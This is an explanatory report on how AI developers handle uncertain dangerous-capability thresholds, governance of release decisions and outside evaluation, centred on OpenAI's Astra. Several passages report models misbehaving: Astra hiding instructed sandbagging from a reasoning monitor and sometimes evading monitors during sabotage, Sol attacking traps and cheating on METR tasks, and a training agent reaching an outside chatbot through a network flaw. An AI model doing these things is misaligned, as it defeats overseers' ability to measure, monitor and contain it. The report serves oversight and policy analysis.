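In May 2025, after the conflicting biology results, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which it had never used before. Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. It had ruled this out for every earlier model but could not clearly do so for Claude Opus 4.

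The new protections included classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also tightened security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, partly by limiting how fast data could leave the systems that stored the weights. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day under the older ASL-2 standard. Most users had little reason to notice the precautions, because they applied to only one model and the deployment protections covered a narrow set of subjects.

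OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. A month earlier, the company had announced that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, and it later cited its preparations for that threshold as a precedent for its handling of Astra. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that it would treat the model as High as a precaution. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added two-stage monitoring, in which a fast classifier picked out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model judged whether the answers were allowed. OpenAI could also ban accounts.

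Neither company gave a probability that its model was dangerous. A company could write "no definitive evidence" or "cannot rule out" if it thought the model was probably dangerous, or if it thought the model almost certainly wasn't. Outsiders could therefore see that each company had been cautious, but not how worried it was.

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI again wrote that it lacked definitive evidence and could not rule the level out. It assessed High capability with hacking challenges and a benchmark called CVE-Bench, both of which it has since retired because newer models saturated them. OpenAI responded with refusal training, automated monitoring and a programme that gives vetted security professionals wider access. A month later it extended the approach to GPT-5.4 Thinking, which AI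 Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* describes as the company's first general-purpose model with protections for High cyber capability.

A High classification in cybersecurity also affects OpenAI's own use of a model. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company needs safeguards against misalignment before it deploys such a model internally on a large scale, because a model that is good at hacking might get around its developer's controls. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that no other category triggers these safeguards. In biology, a precautionary High classification mostly means filters for customers and better security.

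### Precaution in Astra's biology tests

OpenAI's precautionary classification of models as High in biology began as a temporary measure. It was still in place several generations of models later, when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, fourteen months after ChatGPT agent. Astra scored above the company's trigger on three of four tests, though OpenAI suspects that two of the three have become too easy. The company adds that laboratory studies with human participants may eventually change its conclusion.

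One of the three results depended on a cautious scoring assumption. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that people usually pick up by doing the work. Astra answered 63.33% correctly, well below the trigger of 80%, but it refused many of the questions. OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. This prevents refusals from making a model seem less capable than it is. But a model that refused every question would score 100% under the same rule, so the adjusted score becomes a weaker measure of ability as refusals increase.

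At the higher Critical level, OpenAI assumed the opposite. It ran four tests of whether Astra could help an expert design something new and dangerous, and because no score crossed its cutoff, it concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology. Some scores were far below their cutoffs, such as Astra's best score of 0.45 against a cutoff of 0.75 on a test of how well coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals. The gap was narrower on a test about packaging viruses used to deliver genes, where Astra scored 0.528 against 0.600. OpenAI calls these cutoffs preliminary, so the narrower result is weak evidence that Astra is below the Critical level.

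Low scores are also less reassuring for Astra than for its predecessor, Sol. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra secretly underperforming. Astra was following instructions, so the result is not evidence that it deliberately underperformed in the biology tests. Still, the Preparedness Framework calls for testing methods that overcome such behaviour, or for a conservative upper estimate of what the model can do. This matters most when a company uses low scores to justify weaker protections.

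### How Astra became Critical in cybersecurity

Astra's cybersecurity classification changed from a precaution to a firm finding in less than four weeks. On the night of 6 August, after several days of strong results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. A model can reach that level by exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

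OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its weights, and monitored it whenever it worked as an agent, including in training. On 18 August, many paused workloads and the largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold, while smaller training runs went ahead. The company estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

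Meanwhile, the evidence was getting stronger. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI didn't fully trust this score, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one that it remembered. The company therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In the expert-led tests, it broke into the browser and also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

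On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on evidence that was strong but not conclusive. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Its successes included previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and someone who read that phrase strictly could have left Astra at High. OpenAI deserves credit for taking the more cautious reading.

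OpenAI still released the model two days after the designation. It held that the new safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and it had some good evidence. It had set traps in a simulated version of the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without production safeguards, Sol targeted the traps in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

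The main weakness is in the monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. Monitors that also check the model's actions work better. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack one of the traps, a monitor of this kind caught every successful attack. Monitoring is still useful, but the part that relies on reading the model's reasoning works less well on Astra, the first Critical model, than on Sol.

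### Astra and the instruction to halt

The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber ability until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that fell short of its new rules but continued the rest. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before the designation.

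OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The instruction applies to models that have reached the Critical level, and OpenAI had already introduced stronger controls by the time it decided that Astra had reached that level. The framework calls for the company to specify a standard but does not require it to publish one. On this reading, the condition for ending a halt was already met on 1 September, so no halt was required.

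That defence works only if "cannot rule out" did not count as Critical in August. With ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had treated the same kind of doubt as enough to trigger the High safeguards. Had it done the same at the Critical level, the halt would have begun on 7 August and lasted until the company had specified the safeguards. By 18 August, OpenAI had defined stronger security requirements for its frontier research and started to implement them, so a full halt might have lasted less than two weeks. The partial pause was a real sacrifice for the company, but a smaller one than the framework's plain wording would have required if OpenAI had applied it as it had before.

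OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. AI Lab Watch had criticised the 2025 version for not specifying the response to Critical models. In August 2026, OpenAI promised to revise the framework, but it designated Astra under the existing version and released the model two days later. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said that the company was still working on a framework to codify this. OpenAI's November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, is organised around safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Neither document is a new Preparedness Framework, and the April 2025 version appears to be the latest.

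OpenAI designed its Critical safeguards while it was developing the model that needed them. The safeguards may be good, but outsiders have no standard written beforehand to check them against.

### Why Anthropic moved away from fixed triggers

Anthropic had a similar problem with its own policy. With version 3.0 in February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause if the required protections were not ready and began relying much more on regular Risk Reports.

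Inconclusive tests were a large part of the reason. Anthropic explained that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But those tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a laboratory study to help settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that newer models are often available by the time they finish.

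When Anthropic could not rule out a dangerous capability at ASL-3, it could add protections as a precaution. This became harder at the higher levels, where Anthropic thought one company might be unable to provide some of the protections. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that the strongest level of security against state attackers was not yet achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies.

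In the earlier calculation, if protecting the model costs 20 instead of 1, the break-even chance of danger rises from 2.5% to 50%. A rule that requires this protection whenever danger can't be ruled out then looks far too strict to the people who have to follow it, which strengthens the incentive that Williams and Freund described.

Before Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic was finding it difficult to show that new Claude models were below the AI R&D-4 threshold. It began writing the reports required for models above the threshold, which cover the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work, whether or not a model had crossed it. Version 3.0 applies a similar approach more widely.

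Critics worry most about the loss of a clear point at which the company has to stop. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* magazine that without such triggers, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm. Each new model is only a little more capable than the last, so the company can truthfully describe a small increase in each Risk Report. With a fixed trigger, outsiders can also check whether a company paused when it promised to, which is much easier than showing that it broke a promise to weigh the risks carefully.

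Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in the same magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors continued, and denied that the new policy was a U-turn. Anthropic also argued that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

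Both replies have some merit. A promise isn't worth much if a company will reinterpret it when it becomes inconvenient, and Astra shows how that can happen without anyone openly breaking a rule. But Kaplan's reply addresses whether a pause would help, while Painter's concern is whether anyone would notice when one was needed. Regular reports address that concern only if someone outside the company can challenge them effectively, and METR's reviews are an early attempt to do so. Under a policy that treated unresolved doubt about a threshold as a crossing, METR's view that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold would have been enough to require stronger protections.

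### Clauses about competitors

The frameworks also address competition, usually in clauses that let a company relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that safeguards prevent less harm when attackers can use another model.

In the earlier example, suppose a rival has already released a dangerous model without safeguards, and nine out of ten attackers would use it if they couldn't use this company's model. Releasing a second unprotected model then adds 5 units of harm instead of 50. Safeguards would prevent 4 of those 5 units, but their drawbacks equal 1 unit of harm, so they are worth adding only if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 25%, up from 2.5%. A company that puts the chance at 10% should have added safeguards before the rival's release but can now argue for leaving them out.

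The argument is valid for one company that takes its rival's behaviour as fixed. If the rival reasons in the same way, each company can justify leaving its model unprotected by pointing to the other's unprotected model. Each would be right that it would achieve little by being the only one to add safeguards, but most of the harm would disappear if both did.

OpenAI's clause has conditions meant to prevent this. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company may lower its requirements only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

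Those limits are useful, and the need for confirmation puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to relax its requirements. That burden would be heavy in practice, because OpenAI struggled to classify its own model in August with full access to it and would know much less about a competitor's. The condition on overall risk is weaker than it looks, because added risk is measured from a starting point that already includes the rival's model. Several companies could each add a small amount of risk and accurately call it minor. The promise to remain more protective than the other developer limits how far OpenAI can lower its standard, but still allows it to fall to just above that of the least careful company.

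Rivals can also influence the decision in a less visible way. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's safety group should consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. This is part of the ordinary assessment and does not carry the same duty to announce an adjustment.

Anthropic's earlier policy had a similar clause in a footnote. If a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, but it would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 gives competitors a more central role. Anthropic promises to match or exceed their safety efforts, and to delay its own development if it believes both that it is leading AI development and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. If Anthropic were roughly level with its rivals, it could therefore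 conclude that the risk is significant and still have no duty under that promise to delay.

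## Who decides inside the company and who can stop a release

The outcome of a borderline case depends partly on who makes the decision and whether anyone else can block it. At most large AI companies, safety staff write the assessment and executives make the decision. OpenAI is unusual in that a committee of its nonprofit board can halt a release, though little is public about how that power works.

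### A borderline model at OpenAI

Suppose model K, the invented model with mixed biology results, belonged to OpenAI. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, staff would collect the automated test results in a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that affects how to read them. The report would go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group could conclude that K had crossed the threshold, conclude that it had not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.

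If the group treated K as over the threshold, it would also need a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways K could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, and an assessment of the remaining risk. The group could then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stricter conditions. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so it would probably suggest turning off K's biology answers before postponing the launch.

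When members disagree, the chair decides for the group. The framework does not call for a vote, so the chair could recommend releasing K even if most members were against it. It also does not require the group to pass along dissenting views. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, but that record may not include the objections.

The recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person decides whether to accept the residual risk and release the model. Leadership also appoints the advisory group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms, and chooses whom to reappoint. A member who often recommends delay therefore depends for reappointment on the person who receives that advice.

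Leadership can also decide without the group's participation. The framework says the group cannot "filibuster", a rule that matters most when tests are inconclusive. If K's results are unclear, the group would naturally ask for more evidence, and if it could delay the launch until it was satisfied, it would in effect have a veto. OpenAI had a sensible reason to prevent this, because a cautious committee could keep asking for more tests indefinitely. But the rule also allows leadership to refuse if the group wants another three months of tests on K.

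The framework's fast-track rule covers dangers that develop too quickly for the normal process. If OpenAI's understanding of a model's safety suddenly changes, the company can ask the group to handle the report urgently. The chair should also coordinate an immediate response with leadership, but the rule does not authorise the chair to stop a model alone.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework makes the company's Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the European code of practice and gives that subsidiary's board oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes. It does not describe how the Irish board could block a launch. For deployment decisions, it refers readers to the same appendix of the Preparedness Framework.

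### The committee that can halt a release

In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that left a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a business that can pay its investors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by members of two advocacy groups that opposed much of the restructuring, reviews each condition. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, can require measures to reduce risk, including halting a model's release.

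The Preparedness Framework, which predates the restructuring, describes a weaker role for the committee. It lets the committee review decisions and demand reports, and says the board may reverse a decision "where necessary". It does not mention that the committee can halt a release.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". On many other occasions, he said, the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had ended up delaying the model. He also said the company had not pushed back.

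This is good evidence that the power exists in practice, because it is court testimony from the head of the committee. But the public does not know when the two formal requests came or what prompted them. Kolter also described them as requests, and the company complied, so they don't show what would happen if it refused. The informal delays may be just as important. Unlike the advisory group, the committee can apparently delay a launch by asking for more data, which is useful when the evidence is unclear.

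Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can use that power well. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, so outsiders do not know which decisions count as matters of safety and security. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the report found no public evidence of dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. By September 2026, Kolter was still the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, and the restructuring agreements required a second by late October. Two directors who joined in July sit on both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

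The report favors stronger oversight of OpenAI and interprets most gaps in the record accordingly. The committee may have staff even though there is no public evidence of any. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the contract and the number of people who work for the committee, neither of which would reveal anything about its models.

The committee's power to halt a model is of little use if the people running a test don't report the first signs of trouble to it. It is not publicly known whether the committee heard about the earlier warning signs in the Hugging Face break-in. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The committee oversees the development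 of models as well as their release, so these decisions fell within its remit.

### Decisions before release

Since those events, OpenAI has described in more detail how it reviews models between research, staff use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's account of the company's November 2026 document, the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions made at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. This lets the group object earlier than a launch review would, but does not require its approval before a model moves to the next stage.

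People much lower in the company must have the authority to stop a model that is already running, because a committee cannot meet quickly enough. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training used a flaw in the network configuration to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work.

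OpenAI has a central system, the Control Room, that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In a case like the one in September, most of the delay would therefore come from waiting for the order. The system stops the work automatically in the most clear-cut case, when monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet. An automatic rule works there because a model has either connected or it hasn't, but one would be much harder to write for model K.

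The advisory group can only advise on whether to release a model, but it does have the final say on one matter. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish an account of a safety incident, and if staff disagree about whether to publish it, the group decides.

### The Preparedness team

The advisory group relies on others to run the tests and write the reports. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team did much of that work. In December 2025, the company advertised for a new head of preparedness, a post within its Safety Systems organisation. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the job included developing threat models, running capability evaluations and setting risk thresholds. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic, took the job in February 2026.

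In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and had given responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

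In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget corrected its story, apologised, and said it now understood that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. TNW added OpenAI's denial above its original article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but left the article unchanged and noted that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report. TNW reports that Scandinaro now works on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

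The two sides disagree more about whether the team still exists than about how the work is organised. Both describe separate leaders for separate kinds of risk, and OpenAI says the head of safety brings them together. That post had also just changed hands. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the previous head of safety among a group of departures that included the head of ethics and the chief futurist. In early August, soon after leadership changes in both safety and preparedness, OpenAI found for the first time that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability.

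TNW gives a fair account of the arguments for a central team and for placing experts in product teams. A central team can accumulate warnings that nobody acts on, and its members may not know the models as well as the people building them. Experts who work alongside the engineers can spot a problem sooner. But a central team can compare risks across fields, and everyone knows who was responsible for raising the alarm. People inside a product team may also find it harder to recommend delaying their colleagues' launch.

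OpenAI acted cautiously with Astra in August despite the reorganisation. But it has not said who made that decision, so the case is weak evidence about either structure. The new structure will matter most if a specialist in one field thinks a model is too risky and the head of safety disagrees. In that case, the Safety Advisory Group needs to hear from both.

### Two decision-makers at Anthropic

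Anthropic gives the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to make sure the company follows its own safety policy. Under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, staff wrote a report on the model's capabilities and other internal teams commented on it. The two executives then decided whether the company had shown that the model was below the threshold. If they chose to release it, they first had to share their decision, the report and the comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

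Because the policy named both executives, the Responsible Scaling Officer could apparently block a release by withholding approval, which would be a stronger position than OpenAI gives its advisory group. But the officer is not independent of management. Jared Kaplan, who took the role in October 2024, is a co-founder of Anthropic and remained its chief science officer. Combining the roles helps because the person enforcing the policy understands the models and has real influence in the company, but it also means that one of the two people checking a launch has spent months helping to make it possible.

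The board and the Trust had a right to know about the decision, which gave them a chance to object, but the decision did not need their approval. The board's formal role was to approve changes to the policy itself, after consulting the Trust.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the company's board, which can replace the chief executive. But replacing directors takes time and is a drastic way to object to one model, so the Trust is better placed to influence who makes the decisions than to stop an imminent launch.

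Version 3.2 of the policy gave the Trust powers over external review. This is useful now that Anthropic relies so heavily on Risk Reports, because part-time trustees cannot evaluate a model themselves and would otherwise depend on the executives' account. The Trust still cannot directly veto a release. If an outside reviewer told the trustees that Anthropic's reasoning was poor, they would have to persuade the executives or act through the board.

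### The other companies

Google DeepMind comes closest to letting an internal committee make the decision. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level can go into general release only after a corporate governance body finds its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In September 2025, the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that are very good at AI research.

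The framework's examples of such bodies include an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council. In 2025, co-founder Shane Legg led the first, and the chief operating officer co-chaired the second. A council like this can refuse a release, but its leaders are part of the management whose plans it reviews.

Microsoft's February 2025 framework leaves the decision to executive officers or their delegates. Staff who recommend a release must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy it securely. This puts the burden of proof on them. Separately from this process, Microsoft has shared a safety review board with OpenAI.

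Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a leadership team can approve a model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. Under Amazon's framework, from the same month, evaluators must report any result above a critical threshold to the senior vice president in charge of the model's development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders must then approve the safeguards before release. This process works well when a result is clear, but model K might never reach those leaders because its score on the second test was below the level the company had set.

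xAI's August 2025 framework is the least specific about release decisions. It says that the company intends to assign "risk owners", who are responsible for reducing particular risks, but it does not set up a separate body to review a launch.

| Company | Recommends | Decides | Can veto | Must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Safety and Security Committee; the board can also reverse a decision | Safety and Security Committee |
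| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Staff who write the capability report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Either of the two, if both must agree | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Staff who prepare the safety case | Corporate governance body | The same body | No separate body named |
| Microsoft (2025) | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or delegates | No separate body named | No separate body named |
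| Meta (2025) | Staff who assess the model | Leadership team | No separate body named | No separate body named |
| Amazon (2025) | Evaluators and development team | Senior leadership | No separate body named | Development head, security chief and legal counsel, if a result exceeds a threshold |
| xAI (2025) | Risk owners, for their own risks | Not specified | No separate body named | No separate body named |

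### Objections from staff

The people who ran a test often know the most about an unclear result, but they may be several levels below whoever makes the decision. OpenAI lets any employee request a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. Employees can hardly object to a decision without knowing the evidence. They can also report possible violations of the Preparedness Framework, or concerns about how the company is implementing it, and OpenAI says it will track and investigate reports of noncompliance.

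But releasing model K against the advisory group's advice would not violate the framework, which lets leadership overrule the group. An employee who thought the decision was reckless could raise a concern about how the framework was implemented, and the company could truthfully answer that it had followed its rules.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy let staff report noncompliance anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and promised to protect them from retaliation. The officer also helps make the release decision, so the policy called for a separate route to board members for complaints about the officer's conduct. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Microsoft's framework also allows anonymous reports, and xAI's says that employees are protected if they report concerns about imminent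 threats to public safety to government agencies.

California now requires more than these voluntary promises. Under Senate Bill 53, a large developer must give employees who work on the most serious risks a way to report a danger anonymously. The company must give the employee monthly updates and, at least once a quarter, share reports and its responses with its officers and directors. Quarterly reporting helps the board see patterns, but a company can test and release a model in less than a quarter. An employee worried about next week's launch would need someone to pass the report on immediately.

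### One accountable executive or an independent veto

Of these seven companies, only OpenAI is known to have a body outside management that can halt a particular release. Whether the others should do the same depends on how one weighs two kinds of mistake.

A single decision-maker can consider everything at once, including how the model would benefit users and what rivals have already released. A committee responsible only for safety gets blamed if a model causes a disaster, but is rarely blamed for the benefits people miss when a harmless model is withheld. If the committee can also demand more tests indefinitely, it may never approve anything. Dividing the decision can make each party less careful, because an executive may approve a doubtful model expecting the committee to catch any problem.

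The argument for a veto is that the chief executive's incentives favor release. The company gets the revenue from a launch, while most of the harm from a biological or cyber attack would fall on other people. A chief executive who is also worried about competitors has a strong incentive to treat "we found no definitive evidence" as permission to release. Advisers appointed by the chief executive can correct this only if the chief executive listens to them.

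Requiring a second approval could stop more dangerous models but also block more harmless ones. Suppose an executive and a committee would each mistakenly approve 20% of dangerous models and mistakenly block 10% of harmless ones. If a release needs both approvals and their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of dangerous models get through and 19% of harmless ones are blocked.

Suppose the committee has no staff, relies on the executive's own briefing, and copies the executive's answer half the time. Then 12% of dangerous models get through. If it always copies the executive, the figure returns to 20% and the veto achieves nothing. This is why the complaint about staff for OpenAI's committee matters. A committee with full legal power but no independent information could do less good than an advisory group that runs its own tests and has an executive's attention.

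A time limit would largely answer the strongest objection to a veto, which is that it could turn every inconclusive test into an endless delay. The committee could, for example, stop a release for 30 days and extend the stop only by stating in writing what evidence would change its mind. For model K, it might ask for a larger trial with volunteers and say in advance what result would be good enough. In the meantime, the executive could propose a narrower release but could not overrule the committee simply because the launch date had arrived.

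## What outside evaluators and governments can see, require or block

People outside an AI company can have three powers over a release: testing the model, publishing what they find, and stopping the launch. Suppose an outside group tests a model and concludes that it gives novices real help towards a biological weapon. If the group can only test, it tells the company, which decides what to do. If it can also publish, the public learns about the finding, though perhaps not until after the launch. The company needs the group's agreement only if the group can stop the release, and no outside evaluator is known to have that power over a large AI company.

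### Testing by invitation

Companies choose who tests their models before release and what the testers can see. METR mostly measures how well models work alone on long tasks, Apollo Research checks whether models secretly work against their developers, and SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. The British and American governments have their own testing bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both began without regulatory powers and have relied on companies agreeing to show them unreleased models.

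In survey answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and both government institutes as outside testers. It had given assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. But according to the *GPT-4o System Card*, METR and Apollo Research worked on that model only after OpenAI had released the text version.

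OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's usual terms for outside testers. Testers get early versions of a model and some of OpenAI's own results. Those working on biology and cybersecurity have also tried models with and without safeguards, and several groups have read a model's raw reasoning, which can reveal sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests). The terms do not guarantee a minimum testing period, which is a weakness because hurried testing usually draws out less of what a model can do.

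METR had fairly good access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release (METR, 2026). OpenAI provided the final version, a version with fewer restrictions, the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR still could not get a clear measurement on its software tasks because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic tools. In one example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's score therefore depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating, and better access would not have settled how to treat it.

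None of OpenAI's published terms require it to delay a launch after an unfavourable finding. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* acknowledges that METR has not claimed to audit companies or provide meaningful oversight. Outsiders can still change the evidence a company uses to decide. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tried retraining it to see whether an attacker could raise it to the High level in biology or cybersecurity. Outside experts reviewed the method for several weeks. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

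### Permission to publish

OpenAI's testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, confidential information includes anything a tester discovers by using an unreleased model. One excerpt requires written approval for every publication. Another allows researchers to publish without approval if their results come from a publicly released version.

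Under either arrangement, a tester who thinks that model K is too dangerous to release needs the company's permission to warn the public before the launch. If the company cancels K, the public may never learn of the finding. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon would itself be dangerous. But the same terms also cover harmless conclusions such as "the company has not done enough testing".

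OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post about Sol. The communications team's involvement is harder to justify, because its job includes protecting the company's reputation. There is some evidence that such reviews have been mild. Sato, a METR employee, listed what METR had redacted from its GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August 2025, six days before the launch. Sato wrote that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a document not meant as formal oversight.

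METR has also tried a format that does not depend on a launch date. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public details could go into the public report. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, which makes it better at catching risks from internal deployment, but it may not come at the right time to help someone decide whether to release a model next week.

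### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. This access is meant to let evaluators follow decisions as the company makes them and ask staff about what the official documents leave out.

Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. In October, it also started giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team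 has company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. EconoTimes adds that the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. METR may therefore be free to publish a conclusion but not all of the evidence for it.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organisations:

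- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they are examining whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It has preliminarily agreed to a further assessment of the company's monitoring.
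- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

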